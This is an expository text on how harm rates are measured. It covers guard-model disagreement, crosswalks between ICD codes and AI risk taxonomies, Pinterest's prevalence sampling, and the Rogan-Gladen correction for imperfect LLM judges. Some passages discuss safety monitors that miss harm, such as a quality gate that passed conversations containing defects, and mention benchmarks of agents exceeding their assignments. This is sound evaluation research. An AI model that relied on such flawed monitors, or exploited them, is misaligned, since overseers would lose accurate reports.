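
Guard models can also have similar totals but low agreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) studied chatbots that consult documents before answering. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated articles. Three guard models judged all 6,920 responses.

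Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of the responses, Google's ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. Llama Guard and WildGuard had the most different totals but agreed best, with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's total lies between theirs, but its kappas with them were only 0.47 and 0.48. The flag rates and kappas imply that about 56% of the responses flagged by Llama Guard or WildGuard were flagged by both, compared with about 40% for each pair that includes ShieldGemma.

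The flag rates for individual harms, in percent, show where they part:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Explosives | 25.0 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Fraud | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Hate speech | 15.5 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
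| Sexual harassment | 7.5 | 9.7 | 15.0 |

ShieldGemma flags the most answers about weapons and almost none about fraud, and the two differences nearly cancel in its total. Its low rate for fraud probably comes from its harm definition. The researchers ran it with four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, and none of these obviously covers fraud. The gap on chemical weapons is harder to explain that way, because Llama Guard's taxonomy covers them too. A different threshold or errors seem more likely, but we can't tell from flag rates which guard model was right.

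Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two of the three guard models flagged it, which gave an unsafe rate of 17.4%. A majority vote is in effect a fourth definition, and its strictness varies by subject. ShieldGemma hardly ever flags fraud, so the other two models nearly always both have to flag a fraud answer for it to count as unsafe. As a result, the vote flags 13.0% of fraud answers, fewer than either of those two models flags alone.

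Averaged over many responses, the three guard models gave broadly consistent results on how the chatbots compared and which conditions made them less safe. A researcher asking whether retrieved documents make chatbots less safe could therefore probably have used any of the three. The choice matters more for a company deciding which answers to block, because it would block different answers with each model.

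DECODE could choose between its tests by counting deaths, but developers rarely learn what happened after a chatbot gave a harmful answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes a weaker check of the same kind. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each response conveyed the specific information in a reference answer, regardless of tone or warnings. WildGuard's flags matched these judgements best, with a kappa of 0.67, slightly above the highest agreement between any two guard models.

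That is a reason to prefer WildGuard if the concern is chatbots giving out dangerous information. It is a weak reason for other harms, such as abusive language, where the damage doesn't depend on the answer's accuracy. And because all the reference answers came from Wikipedia, a response could convey all the information and still give users nothing they couldn't find with a search.

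## From ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM: crosswalks between categories

Indira Saravanan and Fraser could compare three guard models on fraud and hate speech because they had sorted the questions by subject themselves. Usually each dataset has its own list of categories, and comparing results by category requires a crosswalk, a table that shows how the categories in one list correspond to those in another. Making a crosswalk takes far less work than double coding because nobody has to look at the items again.

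US hospitals needed a crosswalk on October 1, 2015, when they switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. Both are American versions of WHO's disease classification, used to code hospital patients' diagnoses. The switch increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 14,500 to about 70,000. Federal agencies linked the two versions with the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs).

### One map in each direction

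The GEMs consist of two files. As CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) explains, the forward map has an entry for every ICD-9-CM code and lists the ICD-10-CM codes that could replace it. The backward map has an entry for every ICD-10-CM code. Each row pairs one code with one possible translation and carries three flags:

| Flag | Meaning when switched on | Example |
|---|---|---|
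| Approximate | The codes don't cover exactly the same conditions | The old code for microscopic blood in the urine links to three new ones: benign, asymptomatic and other |
| No map | The other set has no acceptable translation | New codes for taking too little of a prescribed drug |
| Combination | The translation needs two or more codes together | "Severe sepsis with septic shock" becomes "severe sepsis" plus "septic shock" |

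The approximate flag is off only when two codes have the same meaning and link only to each other, according to *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, a manual from the US Department of Health and Human Services. "Obstruction of bile duct" meets these conditions, but most entries don't. Even codes with identical titles can differ in meaning. Both sets have a code for "other specified bacterial diseases", but only the ICD-10-CM code includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, because ICD-9-CM gave that disease its own code. In a harm taxonomy too, what an "other" category covers depends on the categories around it.

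*Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* sorts ICD-9-CM codes into five groups. Some have an exact equivalent, some split into several new codes, some merge with others into one new code, and some have no link. Codes in the fifth group, "convoluted", have complex links in both directions.

Categories are hard to link when two systems classify by different attributes. ICD-9-CM classified a pregnancy complication by whether the patient gave birth during that hospital stay, while ICD-10-CM classifies it by trimester. Neither fact implies the other, so HHS could have linked every old code for a complication to every new one. Instead, it adopted simple rules to limit the number of links, and paired the "unspecified" codes only with each other even though their meanings differ. The same problem arises when one harm taxonomy sorts content by subject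 and another has a category for the user's intent. A jailbreak attempt can be about any subject, so a jailbreak category could link to every subject in the other taxonomy.

### There and back again

Mapping a code to the other version and back may not return the original code. Suppose a hospital records a laceration of the right renal artery, which supplies the right kidney, under ICD-10-CM code S35.411A.

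1. The backward map gives 902.41, "injury to renal artery". ICD-9-CM had no way to record the side or the type of injury.
2. The forward map turns 902.41 into S35.403A, "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery".

The record is still true, but it no longer shows that the injury was a cut or that it was on the right side. A map can convert a specific code to a more general one, but it can't add detail that the original code lacks.

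Converting a code to ICD-10-CM and back sometimes changes the diagnosis. ICD-9-CM code 642.62 is for eclampsia (seizures caused by a blood pressure disorder of pregnancy) in a patient who gave birth during the stay and had a complication afterwards. It maps forward to O15.2, eclampsia in the weeks after birth. O15.2 maps back to four codes, and 642.62 isn't among them. The first one listed is for mild or unspecified pre-eclampsia, the same disorder without the seizures, so a researcher who always took the first option would lose the seizures from the patient's coded diagnosis.

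The General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) link ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM codes, but CDC tells users that they are not crosswalks, because the word suggests that the mapping is the same in both directions. Users have to derive a one-to-one map that suits their purpose. For instance, toxic encephalopathy has three possible translations in ICD-9-CM, and a researcher might choose the one with the closest title or the one used most often in the old data. CDC asks users to choose by a consistent rule and write it down. If there are only a few records to convert and the original medical files are available, it is better to code the files again than to use the map.

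### Injuries coded twice in two trauma centers

Injury researchers usually group injuries by broad causes such as falls, firearms and motor vehicle traffic. CDC provides one table that sorts ICD-9-CM codes into these groups and another that sorts ICD-10-CM codes. If the two tables were equivalent, a fall would be counted as a fall under either code set.

Poltavskiy, Fenton and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the implications of the new ICD-10-CM classification system for injury surveillance*, using records from two trauma centers, one in California and one in the Midwest. At each center, coders had coded the same hospital stays under both ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, partly as training for the switch. The ranges below cover causes with at least 20 records under each system.

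| | California | Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Injury records with a cause under both systems | 632 | 520 |
| Comparability ratios | 0.85 to 1.9 | 0.97 to 1.07 |
| Overlap (records under both systems as a share of those under either) | 33% to 94% | 75% to 100% |

Several causes had a ratio of exactly 1 without containing exactly the same records, as "struck by or against" did in the Midwest.

Part of the disagreement comes from new categories. In California, about 13% of the injuries that the old table counted as motor vehicle traffic moved to a new group for vehicle accidents outside traffic. Boundaries between existing categories also moved. Slipping without falling counted as a fall under the old system but counts as overexertion under the new one. Bumping into an object and then falling went from "fall" to "struck by or against". The tables also handle missing information differently. If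 a record doesn't specify how a cyclist was hurt in traffic, the case counts as motor vehicle traffic under the new table but not under the old one, perhaps because the new table's developers assumed that a motor vehicle was probably involved.

Poltavskiy and colleagues also suspect that some coders, while preparing for ICD-10-CM, paid more attention to whether an accident had happened in traffic. If so, the ratio of 0.85 for traffic injuries in California partly reflects more careful reading, which nobody could have predicted by comparing the two tables.

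The size of the effect also differed between the hospitals. Only 1.4% of traffic injuries in the Midwest moved to the new non-traffic group, and the ratio for "other transport" was 1.07 there and 1.9 in California. The Midwestern ratio was closer to 1 even though a different person usually did the second coding there without seeing the first codes, which might have produced more disagreement. In California, one coder usually did both. The hospitals' records came from different years and from states with different reporting rules, so we can't tell from the study what caused the gap. Some categories were also so small that one or two records could noticeably change a ratio. Still, correcting California's figures with the Midwestern ratios would have removed very little of the break in the data.

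### Links between lists of AI risks

There are now many lists of AI risks, so a company that has sorted its systems by one list may have to answer to a regulator or customer who uses another. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) describes IBM's list and a set of open-source tools that link it to others. The links use the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a file format that biomedical researchers developed to connect their own vocabularies.

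IBM's entry for hallucination shows why a crosswalk should describe how linked categories are related. The entry lists two related risks, "confabulation" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and "overreliance" from the software security group OWASP. Confabulation is almost a synonym for hallucination, but overreliance is something people do when they trust a model too much. An SSSOM file can record the relation for each pair, such as an exact, close, broad or narrow match.

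The relation between two categories matters when labels from one are used to test a classifier built on the other. For example, the MLCommons-based category for specialized advice is narrower than Llama Guard 3's, so every response labelled harmful under it also falls within Llama Guard 3's definition. Those responses can test whether Llama Guard 3 misses specialized advice, but the responses labelled safe can't test it for false alarms, since many of them may contain sound advice, which Llama Guard 3 is supposed to flag. If the file listed the two categories as a close match, a tester would not know which responses to rely on.

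Bagehorn and colleagues use the links mainly to help someone who has identified a risk look up its counterparts in other lists, along with detectors and recommended actions. A rough link is good enough for this because a person will read the entry before acting on it.

### How the Aegis 2.0 map affects accuracy

A rough link causes more trouble when it decides whether a model's answer is correct. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know whether their guard model, trained on Aegis 2.0, could name the right category of harm in OpenAI's moderation dataset. The model answers in Aegis categories and the reference labels are OpenAI's, so they drew up a list of acceptable answers:

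| OpenAI's label | Aegis 2.0 categories accepted as correct |
|---|---|
| Sexual | Sexual; profanity |
| Hate | Hate; profanity |
| Harassment | Harassment; profanity |
| Violence | Violence; criminal planning; guns and illegal weapons |
| Graphic violence | Violence; profanity |
| Threatening hate | Hate; threat |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sexual content involving minors | Sexual (minor) |
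| Safe | Safe; needs caution |

Categories do overlap, as the paper argues, since profane content may also be hateful or violent. The reported accuracy is 92%, but the map accepts "profanity" as an answer for four different harms, and profanity was among the categories the model predicted most often on this dataset.

Suppose OpenAI labels 100 messages only as harassment, and a model calls 60 of them harassment, 25 profanity and 15 threats. If only "harassment" counts as correct, the accuracy is 60%. Under the Aegis map, which also accepts "profanity", it is 85%. If "threat" counted too, which seems at least as reasonable as "profanity", it would be 100%. So the map can be too strict as well as too generous, and an accuracy of 92% under this map can't be compared with one that another team measured under a different map.

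The last row involves "needs caution", a label annotators used when they lacked the context to decide. Of the 29,048 examples that people labelled, the majority label was "needs caution" on 3,840, unsafe on 15,012 and safe on 10,196. Ghosh and colleagues counted "needs caution" as safe when they trained their models, which makes 52% of the examples unsafe. Counting it as unsafe would raise the share to 65%. They point out that a company could choose either, since dark humor might be acceptable in a gaming chatbot but not in a business product. But the map accepts "needs caution" as a match for "safe", so a model gets credit for answers that a company counting "needs caution" as unsafe would treat as false alarms.

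### Six categories by written definition

A crosswalk works for two lists, but comparing 20 datasets requires a common scheme. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 safety datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French. The datasets used at least ten incompatible labelling schemes, from a simple offensive-or-not label to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. The researchers mapped them all to six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

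They followed three rules:

- A label belongs in a category only if its written definition fits there. The name isn't enough, and one benchmark's "harassment/discrimination" label went under hate speech.
- A label that spans two categories goes under both, with a note. One Hausa dataset has a single "offensive" label that covers both hate speech and harassment.
- A label that fits nowhere stays outside the scheme. Tests of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information in Swahili ended up there.

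They call the result "a documented judgment, not a measurement" and keep every original label so that readers can redo the mapping. Some readers may want to redo the harassment category, for example, which the scheme defines as conduct directed at an individual. It includes the "obscene" label from a set of online comments, but an obscene comment need not be aimed at anyone.

The map showed that none of the datasets had material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. A developer could easily have missed this serious gap because the datasets' advertised coverage combines all their languages.

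The category scheme can also create an apparent gap. One set of Hausa prompts concerns physical violence against particular people, which fits none of the six categories because the extremism category covers only ideological or communal violence. A reader who looked only at the six columns would not know these prompts exist. One person assessed each dataset in each language and gave written reasons, and the team reviewed the doubtful cases together. Having a second person map the labels independently would show how much of the result depends on individual judgement.

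### GuardZoo and the case for labelling again

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* also began with a crosswalk. To build a single benchmark, GuardZoo, from 32,460 items in nine datasets, it merged overlapping categories into a list of 19 and then combined those that often occurred together, which left 15. But it reports that carrying the old labels over directly "introduces mismatch and noise". Some of the datasets had only safe and unsafe labels, so there was no category to carry over.

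They therefore relabelled every item, accepting a label when three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) agreed on it and sending the rest to human annotators. The annotators had passed a qualifying exam and worked from the category definitions and examples. The researchers checked a first batch of 200 conversations themselves, then sampled new labels daily.

Of the 16,423 items labeled unsafe, 35% fall into more than one category. A crosswalk that gave each old category a single new one would have missed most of these overlaps. The main weakness of the procedure is that the human adjudicators saw only the disputed items. If all three models give an item the same wrong label, nobody will review it. Having people check a random sample of the unanimous labels would be an inexpensive way to measure how often this happens.

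The results for three guard models show how much a category score can depend on whose categories the test uses. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. The "unsafe" score measures whether a model detects harm at all, and the "category" score measures whether it names the right categories for harmful items. The last column covers ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which the team left out of the training data.

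| Model | Unsafe, before training | Category, before training | Category, after training on GuardZoo | Category, after training, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 13.8 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2 | 37.5 | 71.8 | 23.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6 | 48.4 | 71.1 | 44.3 |

Before the models were trained on GuardZoo's scheme, ShieldGemma scored 35 points higher than Llama Guard 3 at naming categories. Afterward, it scored less than one point higher. The original gap probably had little to do with how well the two models recognize harm, since their scores for detecting it were much closer. But the models had also learned what the training datasets look like. All three models did much worse on the two datasets they had not seen, even though the labels followed the same 15 categories.

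### When a crosswalk is enough

Whether to relabel depends on the question. A crosswalk is the right tool for finding out whether any dataset covers self-harm in Hausa, which takes a few well-documented links. It also works for grouping results under broad headings, as long as readers can see which original categories went into each group.

A crosswalk alone is not enough to compare rates. Suppose a platform has 300 posts labelled "abuse" under an old taxonomy, and the crosswalk links "abuse" to both "harassment" and "hate speech" in a new one. Based on the crosswalk alone, anywhere from 0 to 300 of those posts could be hate speech. If annotators relabel a random 100 of the posts and find 40 that are hate speech, the estimate for all 300 is 120, with a 95% interval of roughly 95 to 145. A crosswalk plus a modest sample can therefore produce a useful estimate without relabelling every post.

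The sample also has to include posts labeled harmless under the old taxonomy. If there are 50,000 of those and 1% count as hate speech under the new definition, that adds 500 posts, more than four times as many as came from the "abuse" category. A crosswalk links one harm category to another, so it has no row for these posts. The same omission distorts a classifier's score, because a classifier that correctly flagged all 500 under the new definition would get 500 false positives under the old labels.

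## Pinterest's harm prevalence measure: correcting for classifier error

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, estimates every day how much harmful content its users see, using a sample that includes posts nobody has flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year in several policy areas. A language model labels the sample, so its mistakes affect the estimate. Pinterest can correct for these mistakes with the formula epidemiologists use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

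Pinterest measures the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. If $C_j$ is the number of views that post *j* received in a day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the post violates the policy in force that day and 0 if it doesn't, the prevalence is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Each view of a violating post adds to this figure, so widely seen posts count for more. User reports would be a poor substitute because people don't report many of the harms they see, and some seek out the content.

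### Why risk scores choose the posts but don't label them

Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain very few. Pinterest instead samples posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by the risk score its enforcement models already give them. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that probability, so that oversampling risky posts doesn't inflate the prevalence estimate.

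As a simplified example of the weighting, suppose a platform has 100,000 posts with equal views, and its risk model rates 1,000 of them as high risk. Staff label 500 high-risk posts and find that 100 violate the policy, then label 500 low-risk posts and find that 1 does. Each high-risk post in the sample represents 2 posts and each low-risk post represents 198, so the estimate is 200 + 198 = 398 violating posts, or 0.4%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10.1%.

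About half of the violations in this example are posts that the risk model rated as low risk. If Pinterest used the scores as labels, it would miss all of these posts. The measured prevalence would also change whenever engineers retrained the model or moved its threshold. And if a platform removed everything its model flagged, the prevalence measured with that same model would be zero.

When the scores only guide the sampling, a poor risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value even when the scores were badly degraded, though the 95% interval became 63% wider. In production, using the scores made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. But relying on the scores too heavily widens the interval. When the researchers raised them to the fourth power, 20% of the sampled posts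 were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide because a few low-score posts had very large weights.

### Checking the language model against experts

The language model receives each sampled post with a written policy that experts have reviewed, and returns a label and a short reason. Typical samples are 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, far more than human reviewers could label.

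To check these labels, Pinterest tests the model on a "golden set" of posts labelled by experts and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the golden set in detail. The set deliberately contains many rare and difficult posts, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a model's error rates on it may be very different from those on ordinary traffic. The error rates for the correction therefore have to come from the daily human reviews.

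In one policy area, the models and prompts that Pinterest tried had false positive rates that differed by up to 7 percentage points on expert-labelled posts. Switching between them could therefore look like a change in how common harm is.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways an item can test positive. If *q* is the measured rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

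$$q = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is the true positives and the second is the false positives. Collecting the terms that contain π gives

$$q = \pi \, (Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator is the measured rate minus the false positive rate.

Dobi and colleagues consider a policy that 0.1% of views violate, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 go to violating content, and the model catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. The measured rate is therefore 1,899 in a million, or about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate:

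$$\frac{0.001899 - 0.001}{0.9 - 0.001} = 0.001$$

Raising the model's sensitivity to 100% wouldn't help here, because the measured rate would rise to 0.20%. Halving the false positive rate would lower it to 0.14%. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

### When Pinterest applies the correction

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and tracks the model's errors separately. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers is nearly as large as the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. In the example above, the false positive rate is more than half of the measured rate, so Pinterest would apply the correction.

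The one-tenth rule makes sense for a model with 90% sensitivity. If the model's false positive rate is 0.1%, its misses and false alarms cancel out at a true prevalence of about 1%. The measured rate is then also about 1%, which is where the rule takes effect. At lower prevalence, the measured rate is higher than the true rate.

Leaving out the correction has a statistical advantage, because estimating a very low false positive rate takes many labels. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen harmless posts and find 3 false positives. The estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. Depending on where the true rate falls in that interval, the corrected prevalence in the example could be anywhere from zero to 0.19%. With 100,000 harmless posts and 100 false positives, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

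A change of policy is a different problem, because each day's prevalence is measured under the policy in force that day. Pinterest stores each day's sampled posts with the versions of the policy, prompt and model that produced their labels, and periodically relabels earlier samples so that the figures are comparable. A sample labeled under both policies can serve as a bridging sample, and a language model can produce the second set of labels cheaply. But Pinterest keeps the samples for a limited time, which restricts how far back it can relabel. The model may also make more mistakes under one policy than the other, so both prevalence rates need correcting for these errors before anyone can attribute the difference between them to the policy.

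### The correction in language-model evaluation

Several AI evaluations in 2026 used the same correction for language-model judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit a 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues with a method for applying the correction.

Sometimes the correction makes little difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic detector to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The detector flagged 26.1% of them, and the corrected rate was 26.5%. The rates were close, despite a sensitivity of only 82.5%, because the detector missed about as many vulnerable skills as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, has a judge that flags too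 much. The paper reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, to show how much the result depends on the judge's estimated error rates.

Too few labels can make the correction useless. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. With those figures, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the one uninfected person who tested positive in the earlier study had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%. If one more uninfected person had tested positive, it would be −1.0%.

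The formula produces a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the measured rate is below the estimated false positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used three labels to estimate a judge's specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that there were no cases.

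Error bars don't always show the problem. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common intervals treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in both, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly. In the HIV example, it would run from about −5% to 10%.

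Narrowing the population first can help when events are rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, where about one report in a thousand was a true case. It applied the correction only within a filtered group in which cases were around a thousand times as common, so a small error in specificity mattered much less. The correction can't recover cases that the filter misses.

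### Weak judges and silent ones

The formula is also unreliable when a judge is barely better than chance. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. Dividing by a number close to 0 turns small errors into large ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge is better than chance.

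*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the results can be. Language models graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which includes the right answer but is too wide to be useful.

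Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that avoids dividing by a small number. It takes the judge's overall rate and subtracts the average gap between the judge's labels and human labels on a labelled sample. For example, if a judge flags 30% of all items and 28% of a labelled sample in which people flagged 20%, the estimate is 22%. Chen and colleagues prove that it has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. The method also needs new human labels for each model or population, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old error rates if they still hold.

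Reweighting doesn't help if a judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't give a positive prevalence for any judge that is better than chance.

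In 125 of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs. These notes had no effect on the gate because developers had connected it only to system failures and a few fixed checks. Testing the gate on a few conversations with known defects would probably have exposed this, and is a sensible precaution before trusting any rate of zero.

### Error rates that change with the language

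Even well-measured error rates may not apply to a different population. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems in 11 languages on implicit hate, which contains no slurs or explicit insults, and on harmless messages that resemble hate speech. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, which makes the service that Tuzhykov tested, but all five systems were openly available and came from other developers.

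The table uses their results for Qwen3Guard-8B, counting only its "unsafe" label as a flag. Suppose that half of the messages in each language are implicit hate and half are harmless, and that an analyst corrects every measured rate with the English error rates. If the correction were accurate, every value in the last column would be 50%.

| Language | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured rate | Corrected with English error rates |
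|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 26.2% | 59% | 50% |
| Polish | 81.4% | 31.1% | 56% | 46% |
| Mandarin | 75.7% | 23.0% | 49% | 36% |
| Arabic | 36.6% | 28.7% | 33% | 10% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.9% | 19.9% | 21% | −7% |

The analyst would conclude that hate is five times as common in English as in Arabic, although the true rates are the same. Using each language's own error rates would fix this in principle. But for Hindi in Latin script, the correction divides by only 0.03, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would shift the corrected rate by 33 points.

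These test messages are deliberately difficult, and Qwen3Guard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so its error rates on ordinary traffic will differ. Some of the variation between languages is due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 cases per language, its best and worst results would still differ by 9 points on average. The 55-point gap between English and Arabic sensitivity is far too large for chance to explain.

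Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect caught more of the harmful messages originally written in Ukrainian (92.6%) than of those in English (88.6%). Its false positive rate was also higher in Ukrainian, at 4.3% compared with 1.3%, although the intervals overlap. If those rates are right and 1% of Ukrainian messages are harmful, correcting with the English error rates would give an estimate of 4.4%.

Error rates can also change within a language. The service's sensitivity was 67.9% on English messages written by a language model whose output was not in the main test set, based on only 28 harmful messages. A platform that took its error rates from the main test set could therefore undercount harm in messages written in an unfamiliar style.

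*HaloGuard 1.0* argues that English benchmarks can't show whether a classifier separates harmful from harmless text in the same way in other languages. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, tested five safety classifiers on datasets in 18 languages and found large differences between languages for all five. A small version of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged the English version of a question about how to rob someone in the street, but not the Javanese or Korean versions.

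Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. One of Vajjala's datasets, MultiJail, labels "Who are the people getting married?" as harmful. French annotators judged 55% of the supposedly harmless messages in Sabadin and colleagues' test to be hateful. A system's French false positive rate therefore depends heavily on whose judgement is treated as correct.

### Two correct rates under different definitions

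Sensitivity and specificity are measured against a particular definition of harm, so the correction can only estimate the true rate under that definition. Suppose two platforms have identical traffic, but platform 1 uses definition A, under which 1.0% of posts are harmful, and platform 2 uses definition B, under which 1.5% are.

| | Platform 1, definition A | Platform 2, definition B |
|---|---|---|
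| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Measured rate | 1.40% | 1.40% |
| Corrected rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The platforms appear to have the same amount of harm before the correction, but platform 2 appears to have 50% more afterwards. Both corrected rates are accurate, but they measure different things.

A bridging sample can complete the comparison. Suppose 10,000 random posts from platform 2 give the same totals as the earlier example with classifiers X and Y: 100 harmful under A and 150 under B. Multiplying platform 2's corrected rate of 1.5% by the ratio of A to B, 0.67, gives 1.0% under A, the same as platform 1's rate. The uncertainty in the ratio alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%.

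The comparison needs both steps. Applying the ratio to platform 2's uncorrected rate of 1.40% would give 0.93%. Platform 2 would then seem to have a third less harm than platform 1, whose uncorrected rate is also 1.40%, even though their traffic is identical.

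## Sepsis in United States hospitals: one written rule applied to every record

Correction and bridging both adjust figures produced under different rules. If the original records still exist, researchers can instead ignore the old labels and apply one written rule to every record. In 2017, American researchers did this for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure.

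Most earlier studies had counted sepsis from the diagnosis codes on hospitals' insurance claims, and these counts were rising steeply. But doctors were also becoming more aware of sepsis, and hospitals were changing how they coded it. Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues (2015) noted in *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* that nobody knew whether the rise came from more illness, better diagnosis or different coding.

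### A rule based on treatment and test results

Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, wrote a rule that relied on what hospitals had done for a patient and what the laboratory had measured. A hospital stay counted as sepsis if it met two conditions:

- **Presumed serious infection.** Staff took a blood culture, whatever its result, and gave new antibiotics for at least four days, starting within two days of the culture. Patients who died or left for a hospice or another hospital sooner needed fewer days.
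- **Organ failure.** Within two days of the culture, the patient started on drugs to raise blood pressure, started on a ventilator, had a sharp worsening in a blood measure of the kidneys, liver or platelets, or had a high level of lactate, a sign that tissues may lack oxygen.

The researchers turned the rule into a program and sent it to the organizations that held the records, and each ran it on its own data in a common format. The program found sepsis in 173,690 of 2.9 million adult stays at 409 hospitals in 2014, or 6.0%.

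To measure the trend from 2009 to 2014, the researchers used the hospitals that had older records, with 7.8 million stays in total. They compared the rule with two ways of counting from codes. The narrow one counted only patients with a code for severe sepsis or septic shock, and the broad one added patients with both an infection code and an organ failure code. To see how accurate each method was, doctors read the full records of 510 stays without knowing how the rule or the codes had classified them.

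| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | Count relative to the doctors' | Change per year, 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 69.7% | 70.4% | 0.99 | +0.6% |
| Narrow codes | 32.3% | 75.2% | 0.43 | +10.3% |
| Broad codes | 66.0% | 31.0% | 2.13 | +7.3% |

(The fourth column is sensitivity divided by precision. The trend for the written rule leaves out lactate, for reasons explained below.)

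Sepsis rose by 10.3% a year according to the narrow codes, which compounds to 63% over five years, compared with a five-year rise of 3% under the written rule. The 95% interval for the rule runs from a fall of 2.3% a year to a rise of 3.5% a year, so sepsis may have become somewhat more common, but much more slowly than the narrow codes suggested.

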